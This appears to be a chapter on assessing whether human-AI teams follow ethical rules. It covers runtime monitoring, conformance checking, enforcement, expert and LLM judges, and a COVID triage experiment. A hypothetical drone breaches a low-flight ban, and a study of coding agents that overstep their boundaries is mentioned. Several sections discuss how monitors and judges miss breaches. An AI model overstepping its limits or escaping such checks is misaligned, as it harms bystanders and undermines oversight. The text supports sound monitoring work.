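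The robot records people only through its microphones, cameras and touch sensors and through typed commands. The draft requires the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot, but the operator's name is optional. An investigator might therefore be unable to tell who was giving the robot orders at a particular moment.

When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites its oldest entries. This suits accidents, whose causes usually lie in the few minutes before them, but works less well for permissions, which can matter days later. If the leader authorised low flight over the street on Monday and the drone flew there on Thursday, the recorder may have overwritten the authorisation, and a lawful flight would look like a breach of R1. A team therefore needs to store its permissions separately. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) mentions that the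 project behind the draft had built and tested recorders for two robots, the e-puck and MIRO.

Article 12 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but for most systems the Act does not list what they must contain. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. This records who confirmed a match, but not how carefully they checked it. Providers and users of high-risk systems must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

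These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, lists automatic logging among the postponed duties. The Act does not cover systems that serve exclusively military purposes, so any duty on the drone team to keep logs would have to come from military orders.

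### Checking events as they arrive

Runtime verification is a way of checking a trace while it is still growing. A program called a monitor reads each event as it arrives and returns one of three verdicts on a rule:

- **Satisfied:** every possible continuation of the trace keeps the rule.
- **Violated:** no possible continuation keeps the rule.
- **Undecided:** some continuations keep the rule and others break it.

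The detection at 40 seconds creates a duty under R2. The monitor returns "undecided" at first because the drone still has time to report. The report at 48 seconds changes the verdict to "satisfied". Without a report, the verdict would have changed to "violated" after 50 seconds.

If the order doesn't count as authorisation, R1 is violated at 20 seconds and the monitor starts timing R3's five seconds. The verdict on R3 is undecided until 25 seconds and then becomes violated, because the drone doesn't get above 50 m until 27 seconds. The monitor needs a clock to return this verdict on time. If it ran only when the drone logged something, it would detect the breach of R3 at 27 seconds, when the climb appeared in the log.

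Developers usually turn each rule into a small state machine. For R3, the machine has the states "idle", "waiting" and "broken". A breach of R1 moves it from idle to waiting and starts a timer. A climb above 50 m moves it back to idle, and the end of the timer moves it to broken. The monitor has to store only the current state and the timer, not the whole trace, so it can run on a small drone for hours.

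A standing ban such as R1 can never reach "satisfied" during the mission, because the drone could still fly low. The assessor can record R1 as kept only when the mission is over and the trace is complete. Duties without a deadline are even harder to monitor. If R2 said only that an agent must tell the leader at some point, a monitor could never return "violated", because the report might still come later. It could never return "satisfied" either, because R2 is a standing rule and another hostile might appear.

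### Finding the cheapest repair

A three-valued verdict doesn't show how far a team departed from a procedure. Conformance checking, a technique from process mining (the study of how organisations work through their event logs), measures this by finding the smallest set of edits that would turn the trace into an allowed one. Analysts first build a model of all the allowed sequences of events. An algorithm then lines up the trace with one of these sequences, and the result is an alignment. Each step of an alignment is one of three moves:

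- A match, where the same event occurs in both sequences, normally costs 0.
- A deletion, where the trace contains an event that the allowed sequence lacks, normally costs 1.
- An insertion, where the allowed sequence contains an event that the trace lacks, normally costs 1.

The cost of an alignment A is the sum of the costs of its moves m:

cost(A) = Σ c(m)

The algorithm searches all allowed sequences for the alignment with the lowest cost, A*. Dividing by the cost of the worst case gives a score between 0 and 1:

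fitness = 1 − cost(A*) / cost(worst case)

In the worst case nothing matches, so the algorithm deletes every event in the trace and inserts every event of the shortest allowed sequence.

Suppose the model allows a low flight over civilians, and the climb that ends it, only after an explicit authorisation. The drone team's trace has five events: the order, the low flight, the climb, the detection and the report. The trace can be made to fit the model by deleting the low flight and the climb, which takes two changes, or by inserting an authorisation before the low flight, which takes one. The shortest sequence the model allows is empty, so the worst case is deleting all five events, and the fitness is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

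The lowest-cost repair keeps the flight and inserts the missing authorisation, which only the leader could have given. An assessor might object that nobody should invent a leader's consent after the event, and raise the cost of inserting an authorisation to 3. The algorithm would then delete the flight and the climb instead, and the fitness would fall to 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. This changes both the score and who appears to be at fault, even though the team did the same thing. Whoever sets the costs should therefore do so before seeing the trace and give reasons for them.

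Routine events that match the model also raise fitness. If the drone had logged 95 matching position reports, the trace would have 100 events and the same missing authorisation would give a fitness of 0.99. A basic alignment also compares only the order of events, so it would miss the late climb that broke R3. An analyst can add a penalty for each second of delay, but has to decide how many seconds are as bad as a missing authorisation. A monitor is simpler for a single ban like R1, but alignment is more useful for procedures with many steps, such as admitting a patient to hospital, because it shows which step the staff skipped or performed out of order.

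### When part of the trace is missing

Both methods assume that the trace is complete. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, worked out what a norm monitor can conclude when it isn't. Norm monitors are programs that watch a group of software agents or robots for breaches of shared rules. The conclusions depend on the kind of rule:

| Kind of rule | The monitor observed the act | It observed everyone, and nobody did the act | It observed only some members, and none of them did the act |
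|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Fulfilled | Violated | Unknown |
| Prohibition | Violated | Fulfilled | Unknown |

If there was no authorisation, one position report at 40 m over civilians proves a breach of R1, but a hundred reports at 60 m don't prove that the drone never went lower between them. For R2, one message sent in time proves that the drone complied, but a missing message proves a breach only if the log contains every message.

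A monitor can sometimes infer what it did not observe. In Criado and Such's example, three robots serve six offices, and no robot may move into an office that another occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. Robot 1 starts in office A, robot 2 in D and robot 3 in E. All three move at once, but the cameras film only robot 1 going from A to B. In the next step, a camera films robot 3 leaving A. Robot 3 must therefore have moved from E to A in the previous step, when robot 1 occupied A, so it broke the rule. Robot 2 could have gone from D only to A or E, which were both occupied, so it broke the rule too. Criado and Such say that the monitor "identified" robot 3's violation but only "discovered" robot 2's, because it could not determine which move robot 2 made. When the faster of their two algorithms has to choose a move for robot 2, it picks the move to E, although the robot actually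 went to A.

They tested the idea in simulations with up to 500 offices and 250 robots that moved at random. With cameras in 60 per cent of the corridors, a monitor that used only what it observed caught 55 per cent of the violations. With reconstruction, it identified 71 per cent and discovered another 10 per cent. With cameras in only 20 per cent of the corridors, reconstruction raised the share it caught from 11 to 23 per cent. These figures come from the faster algorithm. An exhaustive search of all possible combinations of moves takes too long except in very small buildings, where it did about equally well. In a separate set of simulations with many rules and actions that depended on each other, the exhaustive search did 18 per cent better on average.

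Reconstruction works here because robots in corridors have few options. The monitor has a map and a list of every possible move, each with a fixed result. An assessor could reason in the same way about the drone. If its height log failed between 19 and 28 seconds, the scale of a photograph taken at 23 seconds might fit only a height of 40 m. Nobody can list everything the bank employee might have done before she pressed "send". She may have looked up the account, asked a colleague or done neither. So the method mostly fills gaps in the agent's record, which was already better than the human's.

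The results also have to account for unknown cases. Suppose the drone followed R1 on 60 flights and broke it on 10, while the records of another 30 are incomplete. The compliance rate is between 60 and 90 per cent. Leaving out the unknown flights gives 86 per cent, which is reasonable if the gaps occurred by chance. But if the radio link fails when the drone drops behind buildings, the drone is most likely to have broken the rule on the flights with gaps.

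### Sharing a breach between the leader and the drone

Suppose an expert rules that the order was not an authorisation. The team has then broken R1 and R3, and the next task is to find out how each member contributed. One way is to change one member's action at a time and rerun the check. The table is based on an assumed climb rate of 2.5 m per second, so the drone takes 4 seconds to climb from 40 m to 50 m.

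| Change to the trace | R1 | R3 |
|---|---|---|
| The leader adds "but stay above 50 m", and the drone obeys | Kept | Does not apply |
| The drone asks whether it may go below 50 m, and the leader says no | Kept | Does not apply |
| The drone starts to climb at 20 s | Broken | Kept |
| The leader notices the height and orders a climb at 22 s | Broken | Broken by 1 s |

Either member could have prevented the breach of R1, even if the other had at first acted no better. Preventing the breach of R3 depended almost entirely on the drone. The leader could have prevented it only if the drone had started climbing by 21 seconds, which left the leader one second to notice the height and give the order.

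The two breaches may have come from a single mistake. If the drone's software misread the order as an authorisation, it would not have registered a breach at 20 seconds, and the drone probably climbed at 27 seconds because it had finished the search. That one misreading would explain both breaches. If the software detected the breach at once and the drone still took seven seconds to climb, there is a separate fault in how it responds. The draft standard's optional field for the robot's decision and its reason would show which of these happened. The verdicts on R1 and R3 are the same either way, but the engineers have one fault to repair in the first case and two in the second.

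The leader contributed to what happened but broke no rule on the list, since R1 and R3 apply to the drone and nothing forbids a vague order. The leader's share of the fault depends on what the leader knew. A leader whose screen showed a crowded street should have foreseen that "closely" could send the drone down over people. If the screen showed only a map, its designer may be partly responsible. The drone can't answer for its own share, so that share also passes to people, such as the developer who decided which words the software treats as permission and whoever wrote R1 without defining "authorised". If a rule required leaders to state a minimum height in every search order, future checks could cover the leader's part too.

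Criado and Such likewise separate detecting a violation from deciding who is responsible for it. Robot 2 was surrounded by occupied offices and had only forbidden moves available, which they say may be a sign of badly designed rules. They add that an agent may have put itself in that position, as when a driver starts a permitted overtaking manoeuvre and can finish it only by speeding. The drone did have a permitted option, since it could have stayed at 60 m and asked.

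The assessor can report all this without dividing the blame into percentages. The entry for R1 might read, "The team flew low over civilians without authorisation from 20 to 27 seconds. The leader ordered a close search without giving a height, and the drone descended without asking."

### Blocking a breach before it happens

A check after the event does not undo a breach. Runtime enforcement goes further than runtime verification because the program that monitors the agent also intervenes when a rule requires it. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built such a program, SLEEC@run.time, for rules in the SLEEC form. One component turns sensor readings into the conditions that the rules use, such as whether a room is too warm. Another applies the rules to those conditions to determine what the robot must do.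 A third translates the result into tasks, which override the robot's existing plans. The rules are separate from the robot's own software, so an operator can replace them while the robot is running.

De Sanctis and colleagues tried the program with nine rules for a robot that helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to their diets in a rehabilitation centre. One rule requires the robot to share a patient's data with someone who asks if the patient has consented and the person has a right to see the data. Otherwise, the robot must refuse and explain why. The researchers generated 750 test cases with random conditions, and the program returned the expected obligations in all of them. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. The time needed to apply the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it was still only about 15 milliseconds for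 39 rules, the size of the largest published set they considered.

The perfect score shows that the program applies the rules as written. The expected answers came from the same rules, and a test program simulated the robot's sensors and actuators, so the robot had no chance to mistake a visitor for a nurse. The measured time also ends when the robot receives the order, so it excludes the robot's movement. The researchers demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot, ARI, which responded correctly. That prototype does not yet support time limits, so it could not enforce R2 or R3.

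An enforcer applies a rule even when the rule is faulty. Under the exercise rule, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. It suspends the session and alerts a nurse if the patient has physical problems, but only if the patient has also done fewer repetitions than expected and has already received encouragement. The robot would therefore show the next exercise to a patient who completed every repetition but was in pain at the end. De Sanctis and colleagues ordered the clauses this way to avoid needless interruptions, and they say the robot's ordinary programming should handle severe problems.

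An enforcer would have had to decide at 20 seconds whether the leader's order allowed the drone to descend, while the assessor could later spend an afternoon discussing that question with an expert. Unless the leader had explicitly mentioned height, the enforcer could refuse the descent and ask for confirmation. If the leader answered within a few seconds, there would be no breach and no dispute. If the leader was under fire and didn't answer, the drone would hover at 60 m and might miss the man it detected at 40 seconds. An enforcer that accepted any order to search closely as permission would avoid that delay, but it would have let the drone descend just as it did. Automatic blocking is therefore best suited to clauses that a machine can check. Where a clause needs judgement, the agent may do better to pause and ask, if somebody has time to answer.

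Blocking also cannot make the team do something a rule requires. To enforce R2, the program would have to send the report itself shortly before the deadline. The program can also control only the agent's side of the team. At the bank, it could hold a reply until the employee confirmed that the recipient held the account, but it could not make her check before she confirmed. Similarly, no program on the drone could have stopped the leader from giving a vague order.

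A team with an enforcer still needs a trace, which should include the attempts the enforcer blocked. Otherwise, a drone that tried forty times to fly low over a market would have the same clean record as one that never tried.

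## Having experts judge, and scoring their verdicts

The one question no program could settle from the drone team's trace was whether "search this street closely" authorised a flight at 40 m. An expert who knows the rules and the work has to decide that. The expert's ruling on which actions in a given case comply with the guidelines is called a reference judgement, and the assessor uses it as the standard for scoring.

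An expert has to judge the clauses that a machine cannot check, cases where two rules conflict, and departures that a guideline allows for good reason. Van den Bosch and colleagues propose that a representative of the authority that issued the guidelines, such as a supervisor or a domain expert, judge these cases. The headquarters that wrote R1 can say what the rule means, whereas an outsider may rule on what it should mean. The team leader's own commander also knows the rules, but may want the mission to appear compliant.

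### Ruling in advance, in context or as a panel

An expert can rule on every option before any team starts work, as a nurse did for the 64 patients in the pandemic triage experiment. The teams' choices then cannot influence the rulings, every team faces the same standard, and more teams can work through the same cases without taking more of the expert's time. However, the method requires a short list of cases and options, and the expert must assume the circumstances in advance. If the expert rules that the next patient must have a bed, a hospital team that has just filled its last one cannot comply.

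*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives an idea of how much such rulings miss. Wu and Gong labelled a set of test cases as violations or safe, ran five language models on them, and then read all 600 resulting traces. After reading the traces, they changed 32 labels, or 5.3 per cent. An error of that size matters little for a team that complies 60 per cent of the time, but it is larger than the difference between teams that comply 97 and 99 per cent of the time. The share of labels that need changing is probably higher in work where each decision changes the options for the next.

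The alternative is to judge each decision afterwards in its context. The expert reads the trace up to the decision and rules on what the team did, taking into account circumstances such as a full ward or a dead radio link. This takes far longer because every decision needs its own ruling. The expert also knows what the team chose, and often what happened as a result.

Members of an expert panel rule separately, discuss the cases on which they differ, and settle on one answer. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen without the discussion. Three legal experts scored each of 120 descriptions of fictional AI systems from 1 (very unlikely to comply with an article of the EU's AI Act) to 5 (very likely). One credit-scoring system received a 1 and two 5s. The researchers used the median as their standard, so the system was recorded as a 5. A panel could have asked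 the dissenter what the other two had missed. One of the study's six annotators also tended to score harshly and another leniently, and leaving both out would have raised the agreement score from 0.65 to 0.79.

Discussion also has a drawback, because two captains may adopt a colonel's view for reasons unrelated to the case. The members should therefore write down their rulings before they talk. The assessor should report the agreement between those rulings, since agreement is always 100 per cent once a panel has settled every case. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), for instance, two people agreed on 27 of 30 runs of AI agents before they resolved the other three.

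### Judging when the outcome is known

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning that an event happened, that it was more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them how the events had ended. He then asked how likely each possible ending had been. People who had been told an ending rated it as more likely than people who had not, and they were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

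Outcome bias is a separate problem that affects judgements of a decision's quality even when the judge knows exactly what the decision-maker knew. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with descriptions of medical decisions and gambles. Participants rated the same thinking as better when the result was good, although those who were asked said results should not count.

Expertise does not remove these effects. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) had 112 anaesthetists judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points. If experts judged one team's successes and another's disasters, their ratings could easily differ by that much even if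 the two teams were equally compliant.

The law guards against hindsight by judging people on what they knew, or should have known, at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), an English court considered the case of two men paralysed by a spinal anaesthetic in 1947. Disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through invisible cracks, a danger the profession learned about only later. Lord Denning refused to "look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", and the hospital was not liable. The United States Supreme Court took the same approach to police force in *Graham v. Connor* (1989), holding that an officer's use of force should be judged by how a reasonable officer on the scene would have seen things.

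This test suits questions of blame and rules that contain words like "reasonable", but not every rule. R1 bans low flight over civilians whether or not anyone knew they were there, so the leader's ignorance may excuse the leader but does not make the flight compliant. Under this test, ignorance is also no excuse if the team could have avoided it, for example by cleaning the drone's lens.

Withholding the outcome from experts works better than telling them to ignore it. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 per cent said yes. Of those who learned that a flood had followed, 57 per cent found the city negligent for not paying. A warning from the judge about hindsight made no significant difference. The assessor can cut the drone's trace at 20 seconds and give the expert only what the leader's screen showed. The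 file should also include decisions that turned out well, or the expert will guess that something went wrong in all of them.

### Measuring how far experts agree

Suppose two experts rate the same 100 decisions:

| | Expert B: compliant | Expert B: non-compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: compliant | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| Expert A: non-compliant | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

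They agree on 75 decisions, so their raw agreement is 0.75. Some of that would happen even if both assigned their verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each expert uses each verdict. Here A says "compliant" 65 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent, so:

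P_e = 0.65 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.39 + 0.14 = 0.53

κ = (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.22 / 0.47 ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts therefore achieved a little under half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

The compliance rate is 65 per cent by A's verdicts and 60 per cent by B's. The two agree that 50 decisions are compliant and disagree about another 25. Depending on how a panel settles those 25, the rate could be anything from 50 to 75 per cent.

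Unreliable verdicts also make teams look more alike. If an expert misjudges 15 per cent of compliant cases and 15 per cent of violations, a team that complies 90 per cent of the time would score 78 per cent, and one that complies 70 per cent of the time would score 64 per cent. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 14, which a small experiment might miss.

Kappa is hard to interpret when breaches are rare. If two experts each flag two decisions in 100, and they flag different ones, they agree on 96 per cent of the decisions, yet kappa is −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of AI coding agents that overstep their boundaries, attributes some near-zero kappas to this effect. Rare breaches can lower kappa in this way, but the two experts in the example also disagreed about every breach that either of them found. Neither the percentage nor kappa shows this alone, so an assessor should publish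 all four counts: decisions flagged by both experts, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither.

### Choices inside a compliance rate

After the experts give their verdicts, the assessor still has to decide what to count. For example, two drone teams might each fly ten missions, with ten assessed decisions per mission. Team A reports ten possible hostiles late in one mission and complies in the other nine. Team B flies low over civilians without authorisation once in each of five missions.

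| Score | Team A | Team B | Better team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that complied | 90 of 100 | 95 of 100 | B |
| Missions without a breach | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | A |
| Breaches weighted by severity (late report 0.5, low flight 4) | 5 | 20 | A |

Counting by decision makes sense when each decision affects a different person, as at the bank's customer desk. Counting by run is better when a single breach makes the whole run a failure, as when a team leaks a patient's file at any point in a long admission. However, longer runs are more likely to fail by this count. A team with a 95 per cent chance of complying at each decision gets through ten decisions without a breach about 60 per cent of the time, but gets through twenty only about 36 per cent of the time.

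The weights in the table come from *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which gives each of 20 rules for a simulated flight-booking agent a severity of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. Failing to mention an upgrade rates 0.5 and booking a forbidden destination rates 4, so eight failures to mention an upgrade count as much as one forbidden booking. Not every airline would accept that weighting. As with the costs of an alignment, somebody has to choose the weights before seeing any results.

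Mishra and colleagues also count each rule at most once per conversation in their severity score, so that a rule that is easy to break does not dominate. Of the auditing programs they compared, the one that found the most violations found breaches of only 7 of the 20 rules, while others found breaches of 11. Counting each rule once gives Team A's terrible mission a score of 0.5 instead of 5. This method suits the search for faulty safeguards, but it ignores the added harm of repeated violations, such as when an employee discloses forty customers' balances in one morning rather than one.

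Team A's ten late reports may share one cause, such as a radio on the wrong channel. Decisions by the same team tend to resemble each other, so 100 decisions from ten teams say less than 100 decisions from 100 teams. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of decisions per team and ρ is the correlation between decisions within a team. With ten decisions per team and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 100 decisions carry as much information as 27 independent ones. At a compliance rate of 80 per cent, the margin of error grows from about 8 percentage points either way to about 15. An assessor who ignores this correlation will mistake differences between a few teams for differences between team designs.

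Unrecorded breaches also raise the compliance rate. Suppose two teams each commit 20 breaches in 100 decisions, and the check catches 18 of the first team's but only 10 of the second's, because the second team's log is poorer. The first team scores 82 per cent and the second 90 per cent. If the log is sound but reviewers miss some breaches, the total can be estimated by having two reviewers work separately and comparing their lists. If one finds 12 breaches, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimate is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, one more than they found between them. The estimate will be too low if some breaches are hard for everyone to spot, and it can't include any that left no mark in the log.

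A compliance rate can also be high because there were few chances to break the rule. The agent that Mishra and colleagues tested rarely got as far as a booking, so it had almost no chance to break the limit on passengers per booking. The rate for each rule should include only decisions to which that rule applied.

### Language models as judges

A language model is an attractive substitute for experts because it can read a thousand traces overnight. In some fields, its verdicts come close to theirs. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, finds a median agreement with experts of 0.83 across 13 studies and a median kappa of 0.78 across ten. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 between its judge model and human raters on rule violations in chatbot replies, compared with 0.76 among the humans.

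Marino and colleagues compared ten models' ratings of compliance with the AI Act with those of their legal experts. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a four-point difference more than a one-point difference. The scores ranged from 0.62 for o3 mini to 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models have since been superseded. The o3 mini model rated a system as more compliant than the experts did in 54 per cent of cases and as less compliant in only 2 per cent. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its leniency but worsened its agreement with the experts. A language model wrote the system descriptions, which may make them easier for other models to judge than a real company's paperwork.

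Results are much worse for some records of what agents do. When Mishra and colleagues checked their judge model on four rules that need interpretation, two human annotators agreed with each other almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.985), but the judge's kappa with them was only 0.084. The judge flagged 77 per cent of the instances as violations, while the humans flagged 20 per cent. The annotators were co-authors and may have shared an understanding of the rules beyond the text, but that can hardly explain 121 false alarms in 207 instances. The judge had seemed dependable beforehand because repeated calls gave the same answer more than 90 per cent of the time, but those consistent answers were often wrong.

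Other judges err in the opposite direction, by missing violations. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge model with the full transcript missed 12 of 27 safety violations that simple rules had caught, and it missed the same 12 when it also had the audit logs. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* used a committee of three 2026 models (Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3). In one set of 30 runs, the committee found only one of the five breaches that people had found. It agreed with people on 24 runs, one fewer than a judge that called every run compliant would have.

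Using more models as judges doesn't necessarily improve the verdicts, since the models may make the same mistakes. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, a majority vote of three models reached a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, compared with 0.75 for the best single model. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 depending on the criterion, so a judge with a high average across rules may still be unable to apply one of them.

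A judge's verdict also depends on what it sees and how the rule is worded. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply seemed to detect between 34 and 76 per cent of four kinds of fault. But none of these faults changed the reply, so the judge could not have detected them and must have flagged the faultless originals just as often. When told to check each step, the same model caught every one of these faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model that called an agent's conduct safe three times in a row, then unsafe when the researchers reworded the policy without changing its content.

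Another difficulty is that questions about open-textured terms, such as "reasonable", may have no single right answer for a model to match. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models what quantity would be reasonable in 25 legal situations, such as the length of a traffic stop. They put the same situations to 500 lay people, about half of whom gave a reasonable quantity and the rest an ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but they varied less and tended to favour the government and corporations. A model judging whether a police team had held a driver for too long might therefore favour the police, and asking it twenty times would not reveal the range of opinion that a human panel would.

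Uniformity can be an advantage where the rule is clear. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the model was unaffected by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which had a marginal effect on the human judges. Ignoring sympathy is helpful when an assessor checks whether a bank's reply went to the account holder, but less so when a guideline requires clinicians to weigh the circumstances.

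An assessor can still use a model after testing it on a sample that experts have judged, rule by rule, and recording its misses and false alarms separately. In principle, the assessor can then use those error rates to correct the share of violations the model reports. The judge in *PROBE* caught 38 of 42 violations (90 per cent) and wrongly flagged 121 of the other 165 instances (73 per cent). Those rates are too close together for a correction to be useful, because an error of one percentage point in the share it flags becomes an error of almost six points in the corrected share of violations.

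### Trust among teammates

Asking team members whether they trust the agent would take even less effort, but trust scores may not distinguish between kinds of ethical violation. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human–Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, Textor, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had participants read scenarios in which an AI teammate recommended actions that either respected or violated ethical principles. Violations affected both how ethical participants considered the AI and how much they trusted it, but only the ethicality ratings depended on the kind of violation.

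According to Van den Bosch and colleagues' account of the study, people who disagreed with the AI's recommendation still trusted it as a teammate to some degree. Textor and colleagues suspected automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions and overlook evidence against them. If they are right, trust is a particularly poor measure of compliance, because the people who trust the agent most are the least likely to notice its breaches.

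How much a breach damages trust depends on what people expected. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, who saw themselves as something like parents to a machine teammate that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its unethical acts and might not trust it less, but they would be less forgiving once they thought it had matured. An unauthorised flight could therefore leave trust intact in the drone's first month but destroy it in the second year, even though the verdict under R1 would be the same. Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Ethical AI*, sensibly measured trust and perceived ethicality separately in forty teams whose AI teammate acted ethically or unethically and then apologised or denied it. Trust scores are still worth collecting alongside compliance verdicts because they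 suggest how closely people are checking the agent's output.

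## A full check, the pandemic triage experiment

In early 2021, Dutch hospitals feared they would soon have too few beds to give every COVID-19 patient normal care, a situation known in the news as "code black". Dutch medical organisations asked a group of ethicists to help draft guidance for such a shortage, as Verweij, van de Vathorst and colleagues recount in *Ethical Advice for an Intensive Care Triage Protocol in the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Code black never happened, but in February 2021 Van den Bosch and colleagues simulated it in a computer model of an emergency unit for their triage experiment.

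### What health professionals made of the task

In November 2020, van der Waa and colleagues first tried the simulation with seven health professionals, three who worked in hospitals and four who had done triage as volunteers. The participants sorted patients while thinking aloud and were then interviewed. They sorted patients alone, then with an agent that gave advice, then with one that took over some of the patients, and finally with one that made every decision using values they had stated in a questionnaire. On average, they rated the match between the simulation and their own idea of triage at 76 out of 100, although two thought the patients arrived too fast.

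Most participants felt in control when the agent only advised. When they divided the patients with the agent, they struggled to keep track of the overall situation, partly because the agent could fill an intensive-care bed that they wanted for someone else. None felt that filling in the questionnaire gave them control over the autonomous agent, even when they could see it acting on their answers.

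Many participants changed their minds when the agent's advice differed from their own first choice. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice actually came from ten people without medical expertise. The researchers had asked them where they would send each patient if beds were unlimited.

The professionals believed that the decisions they made with this advice complied with the guidelines. The study had no reference judgement to test that belief against, but the next experiment added one.

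### The patients and the four conditions

Van den Bosch and colleagues recruited 21 people aged 19 to 47, all with higher education and none from the medical field. Each played a physician with three intensive-care beds, six ward beds and unlimited home treatment. Sixteen patients arrived in each round, and more were severely ill than intensive care could take. A card described each patient's symptoms, fitness, age, gender, marital status and profession. Participants could examine the patients in any order, but a patient might deteriorate or die while waiting for a decision.

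The researchers asked participants to follow the guidelines as closely as possible, but also to look beyond the individual patient and do good for as many people as possible. These instructions can conflict. Where the guidelines gave too little support, participants could do what they thought best.

Everyone played four rounds, each with its own set of 16 patients:

| Condition | What the agent did | What the person did | Position |
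|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing | Placed all 16 patients | Always first |
| Advice | Gave statistics on other patients and recommended a placement | Placed all 16 patients | Random |
| Divided | Placed some patients and passed difficult cases to the person | Placed the rest | Random |
| Autonomous | Placed all 16 patients | Gave instructions beforehand, then watched | Random |

After the round they completed alone, participants stated whether age, gender, marital status and profession should count when intensive-care beds are scarce and, if so, which patients each factor should favor. The researchers built these answers into each participant's agent for the divided and autonomous rounds. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) apply the divided design to firefighting, where an agent would make the less morally sensitive decisions and leave the more sensitive ones to people.

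### How the agent scored a patient

In the divided and autonomous rounds, the agent calculated a triage score for each patient:

triage score = severity + (fitness + age + gender + marital status + profession) / 5

Severity is 1 for mild symptoms, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. Each of the five characteristics counts for between −1 and +1. A patient with a score of 3 or more goes to intensive care, one with at least 2 but less than 3 goes to the ward, and anyone below 2 goes home. If no bed of the right kind is free, the patient gets the next lower level of care.

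The patient in the paper's example is a single, 28-year-old male librarian with moderate symptoms and low fitness. The participant favours older patients, women, married people and care workers. The table compares this participant's agent with the agent of a participant who has no such preferences. The second agent takes its values for age and profession from the guidelines and leaves gender and marital status at zero.

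| | No stated preferences | The participant in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 2 | 2 |
| Low fitness | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Aged 28 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Male | 0 | −1 |
| Single | 0 | −1 |
| Librarian | 0 | −1 |
| Sum of the five characteristics | 0 | −4 |
| Triage score | 2 + 0 = 2.0 | 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 |
| Placement | Ward | Home |

The librarian is therefore no longer assigned to the ward when the agent uses the participant's own values. The paper's second patient, a married 62-year-old nurse with the same symptoms and fitness, scores 2.6 with this participant's agent and gets a ward bed. With the other agent, she would score 2.0 if she had caught the virus on duty and 1.8 if she had not, and would be sent home either way.

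The values also affect who decides. In the divided round, the agent passes patients to the person when the patients' scores are within 0.5 of each other. Without stated preferences, the librarian's and the nurse's scores would differ by at most 0.2, so the person would choose between them. With the example's values, the scores differ by 1.4, so the agent places both patients itself. In this case, a participant with strong views about gender and marriage gets fewer close calls to think about.

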